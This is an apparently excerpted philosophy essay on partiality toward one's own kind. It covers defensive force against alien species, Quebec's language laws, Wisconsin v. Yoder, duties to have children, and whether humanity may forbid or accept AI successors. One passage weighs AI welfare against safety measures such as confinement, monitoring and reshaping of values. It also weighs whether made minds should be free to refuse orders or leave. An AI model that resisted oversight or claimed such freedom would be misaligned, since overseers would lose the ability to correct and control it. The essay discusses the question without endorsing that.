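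In *A Reply to McMahan*, Lazar says that some killings of innocent people are less wrong than others, depending not only on intention but also on whether the victims are defenceless and whether they chose to take the risk. He concludes that close ties can justify the less wrongful killings, including some intentional killings of soldiers.

Even if Lazar is right, his argument gives very little support to species loyalty. On his numbers, Anna's reason to save a human stranger has a weight of 210. Their shared humanity would have to raise this above 1,000, nearly five times as much, before she could permissibly divert a meteor from the stranger onto an alien. Her reason to save her daughter is that strong because the two of them share a life.

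A weaker tie could still make a difference in a close case. If belonging to the same species added a fifth to the reasons for saving someone, the reasons for saving four humans would total 4 × 252 = 1,008. Anna could then kill one alien to save four humans, rather than the five otherwise needed. Aliens could give the same extra weight to saving members of their own species.

### When is defensive force justified?

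Much force against other kinds can be justified without partiality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes a jealous man who is trying to murder a rival. Nearly everyone agrees that the rival may kill him if that is the only way to survive. The usual explanation is that the attacker is *liable* to this harm, meaning that in the circumstances he has no right against it. He can't complain or demand compensation, and he may not fight back.

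Philosophers disagree about what makes someone liable to defensive force. Suppose a homeowner hears that a murderer has escaped from prison. The murderer's innocent twin, whose car has broken down, rings her doorbell, and she aims a shotgun at him. Her mistake is reasonable, so she isn't liable if liability requires blame. But many philosophers think being responsible for an unjust threat is enough, and on their view the twin may shoot her to save himself.

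Defensive force must also be necessary and proportionate. Necessity rules out harm that the defender could avoid, though it doesn't always favour the option that does the least harm. McMahan says in *The Limits of Self-Defense* that a victim should break an attacker's arm rather than inflict a smaller injury on an innocent bystander. Proportionality forbids killing someone to prevent a slap. Defenders may do more harm to an attacker than the attacker threatens to do to them, but they may harm a bystander only to prevent something much worse.

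Some philosophers offer a further justification that does depend on partiality. They hold that defenders may give their own lives extra weight, and so may sometimes kill people who aren't liable, a conclusion that Kagan meant as an objection. In an example from Robert Nozick, the wind blows an innocent person down a well, and someone at the bottom will be crushed unless they shoot the falling person with a ray gun. On this view, the person at the bottom may fire, and the falling person may fire back. The difficulty is explaining why the same extra weight wouldn't let a starving person eat a baby. If the view were applied to species, two innocent kinds that endangered each other by accident could also fight to the death without either doing wrong.

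### Four neighbours

Carlsmith distinguishes between defending one's boundaries against an aggressor, competing with someone who wants different things, and becoming an aggressor oneself. People who talk only about "different values" easily miss these distinctions. The conditions for justified defensive force help to tell the three cases apart.

| The other species | Is anyone liable? | What may humans do? |
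|---|---|---|
| Is attacking humans without just cause | Those responsible for the attack | Use the force needed to stop it, within proportion |
| May attack later | Nobody, unless some of them are already preparing to | Build defences, keep watch and make treaties |
| Is peaceful but will outgrow humans | Nobody | Compete and negotiate |
| Wants the same unclaimed territory | Nobody | Race for it or agree to divide it |

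Suppose the first species has sent a fleet to kill us. The fleet's crews are probably liable, but the species' children are not, and neither are adults who had no part in the attack. Only individuals can be liable, so self-defence can't justify exterminating the species once the fleet has turned back. It is less clear how many attackers one may kill to save one victim. Killing a gang of five to save one person seems proportionate, but many people doubt that there is no limit, particularly if the attackers are partly excused. A fleet crewed by frightened conscripts would raise the same problem on a much larger scale.

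If humans had instead seized the aliens' land and the fleet had come only to drive them out, the human soldiers would be liable to harm and the alien crews would not. Loyalty to humanity doesn't reverse this, and Lazar agrees that our duties to protect people weaken when they are liable to the harm. The resisters in Williams's story have a stronger case for using force, because the aliens want to alter human minds without consent. But the aliens' methods are painless, so there may be a stricter limit on how much force the resisters could use.

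A species that may attack later presents a greater temptation to use force. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it will one day kill a million humans, and that a first strike would remove the danger but kill 100,000 of its members. Without the strike, the expected loss is 10,000 human lives. An impartial person would not strike, but someone who gave human lives more than 10 times the weight (w > 10) and accepted no constraint against striking would. The other species can make the same calculation about us, and once each side suspects that the other has done so, both become more likely to attack.

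Being able to attack us or having an odd way of life doesn't make anyone liable to defensive force. If we strike first because of a reasonable mistake, we are like the homeowner with the shotgun, and our neighbours may be entitled to defend themselves against us. Instead of striking or waiting, we might be able to use shields and inspections to make ourselves safe without killing anyone. But if the neighbours load their ships and give orders for an unjust attack, those responsible may be liable before the first shot, as a murderer is when he raises his gun.

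The economist Robin Hanson thinks much of the fear of future AI systems is partiality toward one's own group. He points out that human values will also change a lot over time, and he expects AI systems to be more like us than people fear, because they will have to fit into human roles. Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AI systems that fit into the economy will share our values. He also observes that some differences are good reasons for fear. If Bob likes murdering people and you don't, you may want to keep him from gaining power without being prejudiced against people called Bob.

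A fair test of our fear of another kind is whether we would be just as afraid of humans with the same record, intentions and power. We also shouldn't assume that a whole kind will act together. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay noted that clever people could perhaps defeat everyone else if they joined forces, but don't because they have no common cause. If some members of a species are planning a war, those defending against them should not treat the other members as accomplices.

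The peaceful species resembles the law-abiding humans who like paperclips. When it overtakes us, we will lose only our lead, which we had no right to keep. If its growth would leave us without food or air, it would no longer be respecting our rights. We may work harder, have more children, argue for our way of life and bargain for a guaranteed share, but we may not cripple the other species to stay ahead. Carlsmith warns that the more differences in values we accept as grounds for force, the more we are asking for either violence or a world in which everyone has the same values.

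A majority might instead try to keep the newcomers out of power by law. Yudkowsky once proposed, partly for reasons of fairness, that anyone able to build an all-powerful AI should have it do what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, not just what its programmers would want. Carlsmith thinks the same considerations could require us to count the wishes of AI systems with moral status too, if they already lived among us. If we left them out because their values would make the future worse by our standards, the programmers could leave out most humans for the same reason.

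A rival for unclaimed territory is a competitor too. If humans sabotage its engines instead of building faster ships, they become the aggressors, and the rival may use force to stop them. Both sides should also check that the territory is uninhabited, since animals may have lived there for millions of years even if no one has claimed it.

Even if aggression were the lesser evil because it saved a whole galaxy from being turned into paperclips, partiality would not be what justified it. A lesser-evil justification depends on how much good the harm does, so it matters whether the galaxy would contain joy or beauty, but not whether the joy would be human. Every kind could also use the lesser-evil argument, since each presumably thinks well of its own plans. A species that doesn't want its neighbours to conquer it for the sake of a better universe has reason to distrust the argument when making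 it.

### When is defence a duty?

People may usually decline to defend themselves. A pacifist may let an attacker kill her, but she can't make that choice for her children, and most of us think parents must protect their children from murderers if they can. Lazar argues that close ties strengthen our reasons to help someone and increase how much we must sacrifice to do so. A man might not have to risk his life to save a stranger from a dangerous current, but he might have to if the swimmer is his son.

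Lazar's account of armies suggests how such duties could add up to the defence of a whole kind. He thinks soldiers act partly on behalf of people who owe protection to their own families and friends but could not provide it alone. If someone attacked humanity, nearly every human would have somebody with a duty to protect them. Together, those duties would require a common defence, even if nobody owed anything to the species as such. The defence would also cover the alien schoolteacher whose friends live in the village. A hermit whom nobody loved would have to rely on the general duty to rescue people when doing so takes little sacrifice, and passing aliens would share that duty.

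This is a duty to protect people's lives and other vital interests. Lazar doubts that we owe it to our children to defend our country's political institutions by force when an invader threatens nothing else. It would be even harder to argue that we owe it to them to keep humans in charge of the galaxy. A duty to defend someone doesn't make every means of defence permissible. Anna must protect her daughter, but she may not kill a stranger and use his organs to save her. Except perhaps in the narrow range of cases Lazar describes, partiality can require force only where it would have been permissible anyway.

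### Minds designed to serve

A species could avoid many conflicts by creating minds that never want anything except to serve it. The philosophers Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad argue that if AI systems have moral status, making them safe for humans may conflict with treating them well. Their makers might confine them, deceive them in tests, watch everything they do and reshape what they want. Doing these things to a human would usually be seriously wrong.

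Although giving a mind the desire to serve from the start may seem gentler, Schwitzgebel argues that it would still be wrong to design a person who gave their own life and interests too little weight, however happy they were. In an example he devised with Mara Garza, a space probe with a mind like ours is delighted to fly into the sun and die for the data it will collect.

One reply is that the designers overrode nobody's wishes, because the probe had none before they made it. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling toward a button that will create Sally, who loves paperclips. If you divert it to a button that creates Bill, who cares about moral rules, you haven't brainwashed Sally. That seems right, but some ways of designing Bill might still be unacceptable. Carlsmith also notes that nearly anyone, even a being who wanted as much suffering as possible, will be glad to have been created with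 the values they have. The probe's delight is therefore very little evidence that its makers treated it fairly.

A better reply is that parents also bring up their children to be helpful, and few people object. But helpful children don't usually think they matter less than the people they help. A made mind could likewise enjoy its work and still be able to refuse a fatal order, ask for something in return, or leave. This would answer much of Schwitzgebel's objection, but it brings back the problem Bradley and Saad describe, since a powerful mind that is free to leave may be dangerous. Until people know how to make such minds both safe and free, they can decline to make them.

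Partialists have a particular reason to be uneasy about servile minds. They usually defend favouring their own kind by saying that everyone else may do the same. A mind built to put its makers first and itself last could never use that permission.

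## May a group coerce its own members so that it survives?

A kind can end without anyone attacking it. Its members may stop having children, leave its culture for another, alter themselves until they are something else, or build successors and make way for them. In these cases, members who want the kind to continue can only persuade the others or coerce them.

Partiality toward one's own kind doesn't help to justify coercing its members. Suppose a law would lower some humans' welfare by 500 units and raise other humans' welfare by 300. An impartial person who added up welfare would reject it. So would someone who gave human welfare ten times the weight of anyone else's, since they would count a loss of 5,000 against a gain of 3,000. The extra weight cancels out because the losers and the gainers are both human. Anyone who wants to coerce members for the sake of the kind must argue either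 that the members would be better off or that the kind's survival matters beyond the good of its members.

### Quebec's future French speakers

Most people in Quebec speak French, but most Canadians speak English. In *The Politics of Recognition*, the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor defends the province's efforts to stay mostly French-speaking. When he wrote, one law stopped francophones and immigrants from sending their children to English-language schools. Another required businesses with more than fifty employees to operate in French, and a third banned commercial signs in any language other than French. Canada's Supreme Court struck down the ban on signs, but thought it reasonable for Quebec to require French alongside another language. The province kept the ban in force through a clause that lets legislatures override such rulings for a limited time.

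Many liberals think a state should treat its citizens fairly and take no side on what makes a life good. Such a state could still protect the French language, as it protects clean air, for anyone who wishes to use it. Taylor thinks Quebec also wanted there to be people in the future who would choose to speak French, so its policies had to create new members of the community as well as serve existing ones. He believes a society can pursue such a goal and remain liberal if it respects people who don't share it and never infringes fundamental liberties, such as free speech and the free practice of religion. He doesn't consider putting up a shop sign in the language of one's choice a fundamental liberty, so he thinks the state may restrict it for a strong reason.

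Even liberals who reject Taylor's view might accept some laws of this sort, because families can face the same problem as the kinds that fished the same sea. Suppose 100 French-speaking families live in a town where French will die out if fewer than 60 of them choose French schools. Each family would gain 2 by choosing an English school and lose 5 if French died out. No single family's choice is likely to decide the outcome, so they may all choose English schools and each end up 3 worse off. Every one of them could sensibly vote for a law that kept them all in French schools.

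But if 20 of the families don't care what happens to French, the law leaves each of them 2 worse off for other people's benefit. Since 60 families are enough, the law could excuse those 20, if officials could tell them apart from families who only claimed not to care.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues in *Multiculturalism* against trying to guarantee a culture's survival. Unlike an endangered species, he says, a culture lasts only if the people who grow up in it find it convincing and carry it on. A state can make this possible, but guaranteeing it would take away the members' freedom to say yes or no, and without that freedom the culture would not really be theirs. Habermas would protect cultures for the sake of their members, who should be able to raise their children in their own heritage without discrimination, and also to change that heritage or leave it. He adds that cultures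 survive through self-criticism and borrowing from outsiders.

Habermas is right about guaranteeing a culture's survival, but Quebec's laws did not do that. A child who attended a French school could still learn English, marry an English speaker and move to Toronto. Small children do not choose their own schools even when the state leaves the choice to their parents. His objection becomes stronger as leaving the group becomes harder. It would be decisive against a law that banned teaching English to francophone children, but it is much weaker against one that made French the ordinary language of school.

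### Outsiders and members

Will Kymlicka, another Canadian philosopher, distinguishes between protecting a group from outsiders and restricting its own members. According to tutor2u's study notes, he calls these "external protections" and "internal restrictions", and approves only of the protections.

Kymlicka (1998), in *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice*, explains why a minority might need protection even when every individual has the usual rights. Governments have often encouraged settlers to move into a minority's homeland until they outnumber the people already there. Canada's first prime minister, John A. Macdonald, looked forward to settlers swamping the Métis, a people of mixed Indigenous and European descent. This can work without anyone losing the right to vote or speak, and the settlers can cite their right to move freely. So minorities may ask for reserved land, for public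 schooling only in the local language, or for newcomers to wait years before they can vote in local elections. Kymlicka thinks majorities are hypocritical when they call such demands illiberal, since they restrict immigration to their own countries for the same reason.

Kymlicka is just as firm that a minority's leaders should have to respect their members' basic rights, because they can oppress people as badly as a national government can. When leaders claim that rights are foreign to the group's traditions, he suspects that they are often protecting their own power to decide what the traditions are.

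The distinction between rules that restrict outsiders and rules that restrict a group's own members is useful, but a single law can be both. Levy's *Classifying Cultural Rights* gives Quebec's limits on English as an example of the first kind and the Mennonite practice of shunning as an example of the second. Yet Quebec's schooling law let Canadian anglophones choose English schools and denied that choice to francophones, whose culture it protected.

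The same difficulty arose in a dispute over Amish children. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Three sets of Amish parents took theirs out at 14 or 15, after eighth grade, to learn farming and housekeeping at home, and a court fined them $5 each. John Hostetler, an expert on Amish society, testified that compulsory high school would eventually destroy the Amish church community in the United States. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the parents on the basis of religious freedom, and said that someone like Thoreau, who rejected his society's values on philosophical grounds, would have had no such claim. The group's survival also counted. Justice Byron White joined the majority because he could not say that two more years of school outweighed the importance of the Amish practice "to the survival of that sect".

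The exemption protected the Amish from the state, but it may also have restricted their children. White noted that many leave the faith when they come of age, and that some might want to be ballet dancers or nuclear physicists. Justice William Douglas thought the courts should have asked the children for their views. Frieda Yoder, who was 15, had testified that she shared her parents' beliefs, so he accepted the ruling in her father's case. Nobody had asked Barbara Miller or Vernon Yutzy, so he dissented in their fathers' cases. The majority answered that the state had never accused the parents of keeping children at home against the children's wishes, and left open what should happen if parents did so.

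Douglas was right that the children's wishes mattered. The survival of the Amish is a good reason to let a willing teenager leave school, but a poor reason to keep an unwilling one at home, since the missed schooling will hurt her if she later leaves the community. A study Douglas cited found that 30% had left one Pennsylvania church, so her leaving is a real possibility. The Amish let people choose in late adolescence whether to be baptized, but someone who left school at 14 has fewer alternatives by then. Asking her at 14 whether she wants to stay in school is also an imperfect safeguard when everyone she loves is Amish. Pennsylvania had tried a compromise in which Amish teenagers spent three hours a week at an Amish vocational school and worked at home the rest of the time.

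Even if a group is wronging its members, it may be unclear who should stop it. Kymlicka reports that many American Indian leaders accept the rights in the US constitution but don't want federal courts to enforce them inside their tribes, because the Supreme Court has a history of approving the conquest that dispossessed them. He would look for more impartial bodies to enforce them. Humans would probably feel the same about an alien court that offered to protect human children from their parents, even if it was right about some of the parents.

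### Could anyone have a duty to have children?

A culture can gain members by attracting adults, but a species needs births. If people stopped having children, would they be failing in a duty?

Many people think that justice requires us to leave a world in which humanity can survive. Gheaus points out in *The Chain of Love and Duty* that it is hard to say whom we would wrong by failing to do so, because our choices affect which people will exist, as in the example of saving fuel for 2200.

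Gheaus starts from two facts that theories of justice between generations often ignore: everyone starts life as a child, and most people regard raising children as a central part of a good life. So we owe the next generation what it will need to raise children. Those children will have the same claim on their own parents, who can meet it only if enough is left for another generation, and so on. Gheaus concludes that we must leave enough for indefinitely many generations. Children who are already alive are among those we owe this to, so the duty doesn't depend on the complaints of people who may never exist.

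This argument requires people to leave the next generation a world fit for raising children. It doesn't require anyone to have a child, and if everybody freely decided not to, nobody would have lost the chance to be a parent.

In a thesis that Gheaus supervised, Plackovic argues that a duty to have children follows from a collective duty to meet people's basic needs. Suppose 1,000 people will need 200 younger people to look after them in old age. If 120 couples each want two children, there will be 240, and nobody else needs to have any. If only 50 couples do, there will be 100 too few, and it isn't obvious who should make up the difference.

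Plackovic also considers the objection that a group could meet its duty in some other way. If machines or visiting aliens could do the nursing, the old people's needs would no longer be a reason to have human children. The 200 carers will also grow old, so someone must eventually go without care, as in Handfield's tragic conflict. Frick's view that humanity has value for its own sake would still give people a reason to have children even if machines did all the nursing, but much more argument would be needed to show that a particular woman must become pregnant.

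There could be a duty to have children even if nobody could legitimately enforce it, contrary to another objection that Plackovic discusses. A man who never visits his dying mother may be doing something wrong, but the police would have no right to force him to go. Making someone do the right thing can wrong them, and forcing a woman to bear a child would wrong her very seriously. It would take control of her body for months, and it could leave the child with a parent who never wanted one. A duty to have children might justify persuasion, generous help for parents and perhaps some blame, without justifying force.

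People who accept conscription can't object to every use of other people's bodies for the common good, since conscripts risk their lives for the survival of the group. But conscription is usually defensible only when necessary to protect people from an attack, and compulsory childbearing would rarely meet that standard. Compulsion also may not work. According to the Prindle Institute, restricting abortion and contraception can raise birth rates, but the gains don't last. Encouragement has limits too, since Poland and Hungary spend 3.5% and 5% of their national income on raising birth rates and have seen only modest gains.

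### Two grounds for forbidding successors

A couple who decide not to have children impose very little on anyone else, but people who build powerful new minds may impose a great deal. A society could forbid building such minds because it would harm people who have not consented. It could also forbid building them to preserve the human kind, even if nobody else would suffer.

Both concerns already appear in the law on genetic engineering. A European convention of 1997 allows doctors to alter a person's genome to prevent or treat disease, but not to change the genomes of that person's descendants. *Germline Engineering and Human Rights* quotes the convention's explanatory notes, which warn that misuse could endanger "not only the individual but the species itself". If doctors could safely remove a deadly disease from a family for good, concern for the individuals would favour the treatment,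 but the convention would still forbid it. Its supporters would have to defend the ban by appealing to the good of the species or to the danger of later abuses.

Both grounds support coercion in the most frightening case involving artificial minds. Suppose 1,000 people at a laboratory accept a 1% chance that their machine will kill everyone. In a world of 8 billion, that amounts to 80 million expected deaths, only 10 of them among the people who accepted the risk. People may impose small risks on others without permission, as they do when they drive to work, but this risk is grave, its victims couldn't avoid it, and nobody would survive to be compensated. These facts justify inspections and a ban without any appeal to partiality, and would give aliens the same reason to stop reckless inventors of their own.

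The grounds come apart in other cases:

| What happens? | Does it harm people who have not consented? | Does it end the human kind? |
|---|---|---|
| A machine kills everyone | Yes | Yes |
| Machines keep humans healthy but captive for ever | Yes | No |
| Over 250 years, all couples freely come to choose artificial children | Not necessarily | Yes |
| A few couples choose artificial children | Not necessarily | No |

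Someone who cared only about preserving the species would not object to the captivity, so preservation can't be all that matters. The slow, voluntary change is the harder case. It is close to what Shiller proposes, since he rejects force. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that some other successionists explicitly oppose human torment and destruction but remain open to replacement. A commenter on *Alignment and succession* imagines someone who spends time with an AI and then freely decides to let it continue as their descendant instead of having biological children. It is hard to say whom that person would be harming.

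But people who still wanted human children might have a complaint. As their neighbours switched to artificial children, their own children would have fewer possible partners, a smaller share of the land and less influence over the law. They would be in much the same position as Kymlicka's minorities when settlers arrive, and they could ask for similar protections, such as reserved territory and limits on how quickly newcomers gained votes. *Alignment and succession* asserts that people and their lineages should be allowed to continue. That is a good reason to protect families who want to remain human, but it gives them no right to force other families to do the same.

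Forbidding everyone to have artificial children would be like Quebec's schooling law on a much larger scale, because it would limit people's choices now so that there would be humans later. But keeping the species alive might require very little coercion. By the highest estimate given earlier, a population needs 40,000 people to stay genetically healthy, so one willing person in 200,000 would be enough. People who want large cities of humans rather than a few villages would have to restrict many more of their neighbours, and could no longer say that the restrictions were necessary to save the species.

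Taylor's distinction between fundamental liberties and lesser privileges helps the preservationist somewhat. The freedom to manufacture a new kind of mind may not be fundamental, even though the freedom to bear a child surely is if any liberty is. A society might tax or limit the making of such minds to secure a human future, as long as it respected those that already existed. A complete ban on a change that every living person wanted would be much harder to justify, since no living person would benefit from it. Couples could still have reason to vote for a ban on themselves if they were in the same position as the French-speaking families, each preferring an artificial child but all regretting the combined result.

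### Who would have to agree to the end of humanity?

Some people want humanity to end whether or not anything replaces it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement of 1991, which openly called for extinction as a good outcome. It also describes a possible future in which more people want to destroy humanity to punish it for past genocides, end suffering, give AI a fresh start or feel powerful. A voluntary movement differs from these would-be destroyers, whatever their motives, because the people it affects consent.

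A plan to kill everyone would need the consent of everyone it killed. That is impossible, because infants can't consent and no parent has the authority to consent on their behalf. In practice, adults wouldn't all agree either. If only one in 10 million of 6 billion adults refused, nobody would have the right to kill those 600 people, even if a majority voted for it. Secretly sterilising everyone would also lack the required consent, even if it caused no pain.

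Dying out through childlessness is different, because people don't need anyone else's permission not to have a child. Humanity could end this way without anyone violating anyone's rights or people ever agreeing that it should end. But almost everyone would have to make the same choice, since a few thousand willing parents might be enough to continue the species. Those parents could refuse sterilisation, but they couldn't make anyone else join them. If only one person still wanted children and nobody would have them with her, the species would end against her wishes, though no one would have wronged her by saying no.

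Nobody can consent to being created, because there is nobody to ask beforehand. People who think it is wrong to create human beings sometimes point this out, but it is equally true of happy lives, miserable lives and artificial minds. Consent can therefore settle only what we may do to those who already exist.

In principle, then, everyone could agree to let humanity die out. But they would have to keep to the agreement for about forty years, because people who were babies when births stopped could grow up and have children.
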